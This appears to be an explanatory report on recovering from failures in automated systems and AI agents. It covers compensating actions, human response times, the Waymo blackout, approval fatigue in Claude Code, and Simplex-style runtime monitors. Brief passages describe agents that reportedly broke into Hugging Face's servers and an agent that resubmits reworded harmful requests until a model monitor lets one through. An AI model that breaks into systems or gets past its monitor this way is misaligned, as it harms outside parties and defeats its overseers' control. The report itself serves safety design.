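Steinder and Franke argue that sagas fit agents poorly, because engineers normally write the compensating actions in advance for a known sequence of steps, and an agent has no such sequence. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) instead attaches a compensating action to each tool. RAC logs every tool call, so nobody has to predict the order in which the agent will act. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but cannot get a car, RAC first retries the car booking, unless the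 error looks permanent, and then looks for an alternative. If both fail, it works backwards through the log, cancelling the hotel and then the flight with the confirmation numbers it recorded.

Other systems leave more of this work to language models. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, in which a model writes the compensating actions when it plans the job, and STRATUS, in which a separate "Undo Agent" reverses a list of recorded actions. Its criticism is that people can audit these rollbacks only after they have run. Perera and colleagues report that on complex problems RAC was 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery led by a language model, in both time and the amount of text the model had to process. Neither measure shows whether the recovery was complete, since a fast one can still leave a booking uncancelled.

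RAC also makes the risky assumption that any tool for which it cannot find a compensating action has no side effects. That is right for a search but wrong for an email, so a rollback could finish without any warning that a message had been sent. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification that may need more work. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a safer rule, which sorts actions beforehand by whether the system can compensate them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group.

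Even a successful compensating action does not erase the original action. In Li's tests, a refunded double charge still counts as a duplicate because the customer was charged twice. Before the refund, the customer may have gone overdrawn, and another agent may have acted on the wrong balance. When several agents share a system, reversing one agent's work may require changing the others' work.

An agent can reduce how much it might have to undo by doing its steps in a suitable order. An agent that books travel can check that a car is available before it pays for the flight, and an agent that writes to customers can keep its messages as drafts until every other step has succeeded. A rollback that includes the drafts can remove them any time before the agent sends them.

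## When can a person step in soon enough?

Voting, restarting and rollback all follow rules that somebody wrote in advance. A person can work out what to do about a fault that no rule covers, but this takes time. Whether the person can still prevent harm depends on a simple condition:

time to detect + time to communicate + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

The time available to step in runs from when the error appears until the damage can no longer be prevented, which may be well before the damage occurs. In that time, news of the error has to reach the person, the person has to act, and the response has to get back and take effect. A braking car, for example, takes time to slow down.

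### A lander, a car and a drifting gauge

Radio delay alone prevents people on Earth from stepping in soon enough during a Mars landing. A signal takes minutes to reach Earth, and the whole descent lasts only minutes. If a sensor fails halfway down, the lander will usually have reached the ground, intact or not, before anyone on Earth learns of the failure. More controllers or better training would not help. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argues that failures that do harm within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. The same rule fits a Mars landing.

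At a road junction, whether a person can step in soon enough depends on if the car is moving. If another vehicle will hit a driverless car in two seconds, no remote assistant can look at the camera images and respond in time, so the car has to brake by itself. If the car has stopped because the traffic light is dark, a person may have a minute before it holds up the traffic behind. The communication delay takes up very little of that minute. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the typical one-way delay between the company's driverless taxis and its remote assistants as 150 milliseconds within the United States and 250 milliseconds from abroad.

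A person in the driving seat is closer but may be distracted, for example by a film. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves but sometimes ask the driver to take over. In one collection of 520 cases, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to make their first deliberate steering or braking movement. The averages of the individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer, so a car that allows only the average time leaves the slower ones in danger. But if the car asks very early, drivers may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it.

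These figures measure when a driver starts to act, but the driver may not yet have understood the situation. Some cars also give the driver less than the average time. In the real-vehicle tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles*, two cars issued a takeover request only about half a second before drifting out of their lane.

Nearly all the difficulty with a slow drift in a data record is in detecting it. Suppose a river gauge reads one millimetre lower each week. Correcting it takes an afternoon, and for months the error makes no practical difference. After two years, however, the gauge reads about 10 centimetres too low, and a flood warning that depends on it will come late, even though no single reading looked wrong. People cannot simply watch for such changes. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention to a display for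 more than about half an hour when very little happened on it.

Automation can also hide a worsening fault. If a pump works harder to make up for a growing leak, the pressure stays normal until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems also monitor unusual changes in the quantities they control.

Detection can also be the slowest step when events move fast. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's agents began breaking into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, on 11 July 2026. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, and the company made the connection to Hugging Face a day later.

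### Voyager 1's five-month repair

The recovery of Voyager 1, the most distant machine people have built, is the best argument for relying on human intervention. On 14 November 2023, the probe stopped sending readable data from more than 24 billion kilometres away. NASA (2024) describes how engineers restored it. They could tell that it still received commands and otherwise ran normally. In early March they sent a command that prompted it to return a readout of the memory in its flight data computer, which packages data for transmission. About 3% of that memory was corrupted, and the engineers traced the problem to a single failed chip. A particle from space may have hit the chip, or the chip may have worn out after 46 years.

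The chip had held part of the computer's program, so the engineers had to store that code elsewhere. No single free space was large enough, so they divided the code into sections, adjusted them to still work together, and updated references to the old location in the rest of the memory. They started with the part that packages engineering data and sent it on 18 April. The signal took 22½ hours to arrive, and the reply took just as long. On 20 April they saw that the change had worked, and they planned to move the code for science data over the following weeks.

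Fixing Voyager 2's 2010 fault required resetting only one bit. Voyager 1's memory failed permanently, and the repair depended on knowing what each piece of code did and what else referred to it. Designers in the 1970s probably could not have written an automatic procedure for this.

The delay was tolerable because the probe's condition was not getting worse while the engineers worked. It had finished its planetary flybys long before, so little was lost except observations. Usable data took 158 days to return, and the engineers spent most of that time understanding the problem. One exchange of signals took 45 hours, about 1% of the total. If the chip had failed just before Voyager 1 reached Saturn, a five-month repair would have come far too late for the encounter. If the fault had stopped the probe from receiving commands, the engineers could not have sent the repair even with years to work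 on it. A spacecraft with a more urgent problem can sometimes enter safe mode to give engineers more time.

### The San Francisco blackout

Even when the radio delay is only a fraction of a second, a person can respond too late if too many machines need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing, and it stays stopped until someone answers.

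Waymo (2026) set out the sequence of events in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. The first signals went dark at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 pm, Waymo began recalling cars to depots because some of its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, the number of confirmation requests rose far above usual, and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 pm that one of the cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, and his texts continued for three hours. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began parking or recalling its cars faster. The service resumed the next day.

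Most of the crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars spent some time in the affected area. The company logged 1,593 stops there of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars by hand. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so dividing them by the number of signals would not give a failure rate. (The county transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that over 1,500 *robotaxis* stalled. This is probably a count of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.)

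At a hearing in January, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA counts at least three cars that hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters heading to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The surge also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for first responders, so the people trying to get the cars moved had to wait.

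At first, experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo later blamed the backlog instead. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a second mobile network would not fix a shortage of staff. Most of the evidence for the backlog comes from Waymo, which declined to tell the city's supervisors how many cars it has per remote operator or how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic. In February 2026 it did disclose that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

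Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems, and warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of them blocking the roads. By Waymo's own account, it suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge began, which supports him. It is less clear that Waymo should have stopped at noon, when the first signals failed, because the cars were still coping then and the blackout also forced the city's rail services to cut back.

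### How a queue gets out of hand

A small team can serve a large fleet because cars normally need help at different times and for unrelated reasons, such as roadworks or a street parade. During the blackout, hundreds of cars had the same problem at once. This was a common-cause failure in staffing, because the team was large enough only while requests were independent.

Suppose a team can answer 20 requests a minute and usually receives 10, so hardly anyone waits. A blackout then raises demand to 100 a minute. The backlog grows by 80 requests a minute and reaches 800 after ten minutes. The next car to join the queue will wait 40 minutes. Even if demand drops straight back to 10, the team can reduce the backlog by only 10 a minute and needs 80 minutes to clear it.

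| What the company does | Requests waiting after ten minutes | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 800 | 40 minutes |
| Has twice as many staff from the start | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Cuts demand back to 10 a minute after two minutes | 80 | 4 minutes |
| Prevents the extra requests altogether | 0 | almost none |

Doubling the staff helps less than removing the extra requests two minutes into the surge. A real queue can't grow beyond the number of cars in the fleet, because each waiting car needs only one answer, but at that limit every car has stopped.

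The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that companies may rank and assign requests poorly, which could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause, though he calls this speculation. He also noticed some robotaxis blocking others in images of the blackout, so an assistant who answers strictly in order of arrival may clear a car to move while another car still blocks it. In the invented queue, a car that stops in front of a fire engine at the ten-minute mark waits 40 minutes if it joins the back of the line, but only a few seconds if it is moved to the front.

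Waymo's changes mostly reduce demand. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals spike. They can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there enough context to cross with fewer requests. Waymo's Chinmay Jain says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". The company had introduced the confirmation checks early on, when it had far fewer cars. It also told the supervisors that it had set up a system to prioritize problems and given its hotline staff more training.

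By the arithmetic above, this is the right approach for another blackout. An earthquake would raise different problems, such as cracked roads or fallen power lines, which a blackout marker would not address. Koopman has proposed that Waymo hold mock disaster drills with city officials, which could reveal such gaps before a real emergency.

### What automation leaves for the operator

Bainbridge's 1983 paper explains why a person who has enough time may still respond badly. Designers often regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to include the hardest cases.

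Operators lose practice while automation runs the process. Experienced operators can adjust an industrial process with few changes so that it settles smoothly at the new level, while inexperienced ones repeatedly overshoot and correct. These skills fade without use, so someone who has only watched the automation for years may perform like a beginner. Yet the operator takes over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, because people learn it by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would never acquire.

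Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone responding to an alarm has no time for this and, if the decision is urgent, must make it with very little information. Even Beresheet's controllers, who were following the descent, misjudged what restarting a sensor would do.

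Remote assistants for driverless cars start without this background by design. Waymo's assistants answer specific requests rather than monitoring a car continuously. The car can reject their advice, but this safeguard does not always work. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The report mentions outdated images and unfamiliarity with American road rules as possible causes but does not establish either. Outsiders cannot tell how common such mistakes are, because all seven companies that the senator asked refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

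Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training should teach general strategies as well as set responses. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Her paper does not measure how quickly skills fade, and a remote assistant's skills differ from a plant operator's. But long periods without practice are enough for skills to fade, which is also a concern for clinicians who rely on AI advice.

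### Approvals that nobody reads

Designers can give people more time by making an agent wait for permission before each action. An action can't cause harm until someone approves it, so in principle that person has as long as they need, but people who receive many such requests stop reading them closely.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command. This alone does not prove carelessness, because most commands are probably harmless. To test whether people would notice a harmful one, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent. Once per session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after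 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to promote an automatic check that replaces most of the requests, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Even if ordinary users were three times as attentive, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

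People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many of them may want something different, so this figure does not measure how often they catch dangerous plans. It does suggest that they read the plans and form opinions on them, which is more than they appear to do when they have many individual commands to approve.

### Before, during or after the action

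People can approve an action beforehand, supervise it while it happens, or repair the damage afterwards. The response-time condition applies differently to each.

| When the person acts | What has to be true | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Before (approval) | Waiting for an answer does no harm | Requests pile up, or people approve them unread |
| During (supervision) | The person can detect, understand and stop the problem before harm occurs | Attention lapses, or the problem develops too fast |
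| Afterwards (repair) | Somebody notices the damage and can still reverse it | The damage is permanent, or nobody finds it |

Waymo's confirmation requests were a form of approval before action, and the blackout shows why the first condition matters. A car can wait at the kerb for hours, but in a junction it blocks ambulances. If waiting does harm, the system needs an acceptable fallback, such as pulling over, when no answer comes.

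A supervisor has to detect and respond to faults in real time, so supervision works best when an automatic alarm monitors the system and a person handles the few cases it flags. Repair suits mistakes that are easy to reverse. Voyager 1's engineers relied on it, as does anyone who restores a deleted file from a backup. Repair doesn't help with a leaked password unless someone changes it before an attacker uses it.

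A single agent can combine all three. If an agent handles a company's invoices, a manager might approve each payment above €10,000 and each new supplier. An alarm could stop the agent and call someone if it made 50 payments in an hour instead of the usual five. An accountant could correct wrongly filed invoices at the end of the month. The manager would then see only a few requests a week and could read them properly.

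Waymo's blackout marker also lets a person decide once that a district has lost power, instead of answering the same request from hundreds of cars. But a mistake in that decision would affect every car in the district, so it is worth having a second person check it.

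## Can a simple, verified backup keep an unverified agent safe?

When a person cannot intervene in time, a program sometimes can. In *runtime assurance*, a controller that nobody can fully verify normally operates the system, and a monitor switches to a trusted backup before the controller can cause harm. The backup has to be safe, but it doesn't have to do the controller's job well. For example, a self-driving car's backup might only be able to brake. It couldn't complete a trip, but engineers can prove far more about it than about the neural network that normally drives the car.

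Voting among redundant components helps only if they produce different errors. Runtime assurance can keep a system safe even if its main controller is often wrong, as long as the monitor and the backup work correctly.

### How the Simplex architecture works

The classic design, the *Simplex architecture*, dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. An *advanced controller*, built for performance, normally runs the system. A monitor determines when a simpler backup should take over, and a switch transfers control. Engineers certify everything except the advanced controller in advance.

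The system repeats these steps at every control interval:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the system would reach by the next check if it followed that command.
3. If the backup could still prevent harm from that state, the switch lets the command through.
4. Otherwise the switch discards the command and gives control to the backup.

The safety proof does not depend on how the advanced controller works. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the proof when they change that controller, and that the proof gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. A company could retrain a neural network controller every week and keep the same proof. They still warn against using runtime assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the advanced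 controller. If the backup has to take over every few seconds, the system may stay safe but never finish its task.

### Switching while the backup can still help

The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the backup can still prevent harm. It is smaller than the set of states in which no harm has happened yet. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no backup can prevent the crash.

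Write f(s) for the state that follows state s when the backup is in control. The recoverable set R is the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

- R contains no harmful state.
- If s is in R, then f(s) is also in R.

The backup keeps the system in R from then on if it takes over while the system is still in R, but the proof doesn't apply if it takes over even one step too late.

For a car braking in front of an obstacle, the boundary of R is easy to calculate. A car with speed v and braking a needs a distance of v² ÷ 2a to stop. At 20 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², that is 400 ÷ 10 = 40 metres. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the car covers another 2 metres between checks, so the backup must take over at any check where the obstacle is less than 42 metres away. If the obstacle is 43 metres away at one check, the advanced controller keeps control, because the car will still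 have 41 metres to stop at the next. At that next check the backup brakes, because waiting for another would leave only 39 metres, and the car stops 1 metre from the obstacle.

The 42-metre limit is right only if the car holds its speed between checks. If the advanced controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² during that tenth of a second, the limit would have to be about 43.2 metres. A mistake about the brakes matters much more. If a wet road halves the car's deceleration, a car that starts to brake 40 metres from an obstacle hits it at about 14 m/s (50 km/h).

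The recoverable set also depends on what the backup can do. A backup that can steer around an obstacle as well as brake can wait longer before it takes over, so it interrupts the agent less often, but it is harder to verify.

### Adjusting commands and checking plans

Full braking is a crude response to a command that is only slightly unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that change the command as little as safety allows. Suppose the car is 42.5 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s and the advanced controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s². A filter could reduce this to about 1.2 m/s², the highest acceleration that would still let the car stop in time if it braked at the next check. The car would then need to brake fully at that check, so practical filters begin to intervene earlier and more smoothly.

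Both approaches need engineers to work out in advance which states are recoverable, which may be too difficult for complicated machines. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the backup's plan during operation instead. At each step, the backup proposes a sequence of commands that starts with the advanced controller's next command and ends in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as standing still. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the monitor stores it and carries out the first command. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor continues with the last plan it stored.

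The safety proof is that the system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one to follow. Neither controller has to be correct, but the monitor must be correct and have an accurate model of the machine.

Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s that flew towards each other across a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system that engineers had analysed mostly for two aircraft. With three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other when the networks flew alone. Black-Box Simplex kept all three at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone were again unsafe, while Black-Box Simplex kept a minimum separation of 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

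Black-Box Simplex also let the aircraft fly much straighter paths. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the planes on wide detours that kept them 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass 1,600 feet apart. The half-foot margin in the 15-aircraft case is enough only if the monitor knows every position exactly, so a real system would need to require more distance between aircraft.

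### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stays off after a dangerous command until someone turns it back on. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets a neural network resume control once the system is well inside the recoverable set. While the backup is in control, the network keeps proposing commands. The system simulates their effects without carrying them out, and retrains the network with a large penalty for any command that would have taken the system out of the recoverable set.

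They first tried this on a simulated rover crossing a field of obstacles. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the network about 71,000 retraining updates. They then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 starting points:

| Result without the backup | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
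| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

The retrained network was much better, but the remaining eight failures are a good reason to keep the backup.

Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin automatically to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can push blood glucose dangerously low, and the pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered, so the backup can only turn the pump off. A state was recoverable if glucose would stay above 4 mmol/L with the pump off. The researchers undertrained the network so that it would make mistakes. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Without the backup, the original network reached an unrecoverable state from all 1,000 test starting points, and the retrained network never did.

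Turning off the pump protects only against a further overdose. It lets glucose rise, and a patient cannot go without insulin indefinitely. The experiment also relied on a mathematical model of the patient. Phan and colleagues note that a controller may perform poorly because a real patient differs from the model used in training. If the monitor uses that model to predict glucose, the same difference could make its predictions wrong.

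How designers train a network that has a backup also matters. In a separate test, Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pole. For some, the backup replaced each bad command and the network learned only from the replacement. Without the backup, these controllers produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while controllers penalized for their own bad commands never did. A network that never learns the consequences of its mistakes may work well only while a backup corrects them.

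### Auto GCAS in fighter jets

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot as the unverified controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain. If the system predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level at the last moment and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The pilot can override it.

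Hobbs and colleagues recount a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor saw the dive from another aircraft and called on him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had recognized the problem in time but had no way to control the student's jet.

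The latest count from the Air Force Research Laboratory, the system's military developer, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014 (*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*). Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated. The laboratory's earlier count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020.

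This is strong evidence that the method works outside simulation. It doesn't give a success rate, because a count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, but the saves alone cannot confirm that.

Auto GCAS waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when needed to prevent a collision. Pilots would have good reason to switch off a system that kept interrupting normal flight. Testing also had to show that the recovery was safe. Before the system entered service, test crews completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

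### Where the guarantee can fail

A backup can fail if its data is wrong or if it shares a computer with the controller it protects. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, so it may not protect a pilot from a hill that the database puts in the wrong place. After an F-16 without Auto GCAS crashed off Taiwan in January 2026, the former instructor Huang Yang-te warned against blaming the missing system. He explained in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that Auto GCAS takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot work if that computer fails.

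The prediction can be wrong even if every sensor works. Hobbs and colleagues note that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds if the real machine deviates significantly from the model. A monitor can allow for some error by calculating all the states the machine might reach instead of a single path. In Mehmood and colleagues' tests with seven robots, this calculation took about two milliseconds. However, the range of possible states widens the further ahead the monitor predicts, and a monitor that allows for every possibility may block almost every action.

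The backup also needs somewhere safe to take the system. A car can pull over and a drone can land, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of such aircraft could fly in separate circles until people intervene, which works only while the fuel lasts. Stopping a car is not always safe either. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's stationary taxis avoided collisions but delayed emergency vehicles. A monitor that counts only collisions as harm would have classified those stops as safe.

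Engineers can also express some broader goals as conditions. In their 2017 paper, Phan and colleagues ensured that a rover never ran out of power. The rover's monitor compared the remaining charge with the energy used since the last power station, because the backup could always retrace the route using no more than that energy. When the charge got close to this limit, the rover turned back.

The rover had separate programs for choosing destinations and for steering, each with its own backup, and both had to switch to their backups together. If only the destination program had switched, its backup would have sent the rover back to the station, but the advanced steering program could still have taken a longer route and drained the battery. Two programs that are each safe alone may therefore be unsafe together.

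### Detecting the obstacle in the first place

A monitor that relies on the distance to an obstacle must first detect the obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applies runtime assurance to this problem in self-driving cars. A neural network does most of the perception, but a separate safety layer looks for obstacles with a conventional algorithm that groups laser distance measurements. Earlier work proved that this algorithm detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings.

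The formula leads to a speed limit. With invented values of 0.01 for k and 0.1 metres for b, the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle 0.5 metres high from 40 metres away. Given the brakes and check interval from the earlier example, the car can safely travel at up to 19.5 m/s. For an obstacle 0.3 metres high, guaranteed detection starts at 20 metres and the limit falls to about 13.7 m/s. To set the limit, designers therefore have to decide which obstacles are small enough for the car to ignore.

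In an earlier design, the safety layer stopped the car completely whenever it found a dangerous obstacle that the network had missed. Bansal and colleagues have the safety layer first send the driving software the limits its plan would violate, so that the software can produce a new plan. The safety layer overrides the software only if the new plan is also unsafe. They prove that the chosen action is always safe if the check never approves an unsafe action and the safety layer always has a safe action available.

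They also let the safety layer use some of the neural network's output, which safety standards normally forbid. Their main example is lane position, which helps the safety layer decide how to respond to an obstacle. They argue that this can preserve the original guarantee because lane detection and obstacle detection do not use each other's results. But that does not show that the two fail independently, since they may use the same sensors, and glare or a dirty lens could disturb both at once. The guarantee also covers only whether an obstacle exists, not whether the network can tell a child from a cardboard box.

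### Enforcing rules on a language agent

A similar arrangement can work for a language agent if all its actions must pass through a program it cannot change. The agent proposes a tool call, and the program runs it only if it satisfies the rules. Otherwise, the program can refuse, save a draft or ask a person. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda for robots and vehicles that use large AI models. It has the models help interpret scenes and suggest plans without directly controlling the machine, and it calls for independent checks of their output wherever engineers can formally specify what is correct.

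Some rules are easy to enforce. A program can refuse to delete files by wildcard or to pay an account that is not on an approved list. It only has to read the details of the call, so it doesn't matter how persuasively the agent explains its reasons.

Such enforcement can prevent harm without blocking useful work. In Li's tests of repeated payments, agents rarely repeated or skipped an action when the surrounding software attached the idempotency keys. This was a favourable case, because the rule was precise and the services could recognise a repeated key.

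An agent can obey rules that apply to one action at a time and still do harm. An agent with a limit of €10,000 per payment can make 20 payments of €9,000 and spend €180,000. The monitor needs a running total, much as the rover's monitor needed a record of the energy used. Rules can also block legitimate work. A ban on bulk deletion would stop an agent from erasing a former customer's data, even if the customer had asked for this and the law required it.

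Designers can often have a monitor check whether someone could undo an action instead of judging whether it is harmful. The monitor might allow a deletion only if a recent copy exists in storage that the agent cannot reach, or hold each outgoing email for ten minutes so that a person can cancel it. The recoverable set is then the states from which people can still reverse everything the agent has done. A program can test this without understanding the agent's purpose. Nobody can undo the leak of a trade secret, so actions that could reveal confidential information need a different rule or a person's approval.

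### Using another model as the monitor

If nobody can write a suitable rule, a second language model can judge each action. Its value depends on both how many harmful actions it stops and how many useful ones it blocks. Mehmood and colleagues make the same point about aircraft and robots, noting that a monitor that rejects every new plan is safe but useless.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful:

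| Checker | Harmful actions stopped | Useful actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Stops 90% of harmful actions, blocks 2% of useful ones | 9 | 200 |
| Stops 99% of harmful actions, blocks 10% of useful ones | 10 | 999 |
| Blocks everything | 10 | 9,990 |

The first checker is probably the best of the three for most businesses, but only 9 of the 209 actions it blocks are harmful. If a person reviewed all 209 and was no more careful than the testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment, they would let through about eight of the nine harmful actions. People may pay more attention to an action that a checker has already flagged, but designers should measure this before relying on it.

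The checker can also share the agent's mistakes, as the model judges in Kim and colleagues' study did. It should help to show the checker facts that the agent didn't supply, such as how many records a command would delete and when anyone last used them.

Letting the agent try again after a refusal creates another problem. Retrying is safe in Bansal and colleagues' design because the proof assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action. A language model used as the check offers no such guarantee. If it misses 10% of harmful actions and the agent submits five versions of the same harmful request, the chance that at least one gets through is 41%, assuming independent judgements. The agent doesn't have to be trying to deceive anyone, since it may just be looking for a version that works. Limiting repeated attempts would help, as would calling a person after the second refusal.

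### Why "do not harm the business" is hard to monitor

Auto GCAS has to prevent an aircraft from crashing into the ground. It can measure the aircraft's position, use physics to predict its path for the next few seconds, and calculate the last moment at which pulling up will still work. Suppose instead that an agent sets prices for an online shop, and the owners tell it not to harm the business. No sensor measures whether a price change harms the business. A 25% discount on everything could bankrupt the shop, or it could be a sensible way to clear stock before moving to a smaller warehouse.

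The effects may also take weeks to appear, and customers who leave rarely explain why. Nobody has a model of customers as reliable as the equations for a diving aircraft. Without one, a monitor can't calculate which price changes the shop could still recover from, so it has no clear point at which to switch to the backup. Choosing a backup is also difficult. Even restoring yesterday's prices would lose the shop money on every sale if its suppliers had raised their own prices overnight.

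The owners can still turn part of the instruction into conditions that a program can check. They might forbid sales below cost without approval, limit price changes to 10% a day, and stop the agent if the day's losses reach €5,000. These limits would prevent a sudden disaster, but the agent could still slowly drive away loyal customers with prices that were always a little too high, and someone would have to read the complaints to find out.

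## How do spacecraft recover when nobody can reach them?

To survive, a spacecraft needs electrical power, tolerable temperatures and a working radio, all of which are easy to measure. As long as it has all three, people on Earth can study a problem for months, as they did with Voyager 1. Onboard fault protection software keeps the spacecraft in this condition until they can help.

### From a limit check to safe mode

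Much of fault protection consists of limit checks, which compare a measurement with an allowed range. Suppose a fuel tank should stay below 40 °C and its heater sticks on. The computer waits for several high readings in a row, because a single one may be noise. It then cuts power to that heater and uses a spare from then on. If the temperature still rises, the computer puts the whole spacecraft into safe mode.

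A spacecraft can also check for something that should have happened but hasn't. If no command has arrived from Earth for a long time, the receiver may be broken, and a broken receiver can't pick up a command to fix it. Spacecraft can therefore treat a long silence as a fault and enter safe mode.

In safe mode, a spacecraft turns off its science instruments and other non-essential equipment. Its first priority is to control which way it points, because a tumbling spacecraft can overheat, freeze or drain its battery. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) sets out the steps for Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray satellite:

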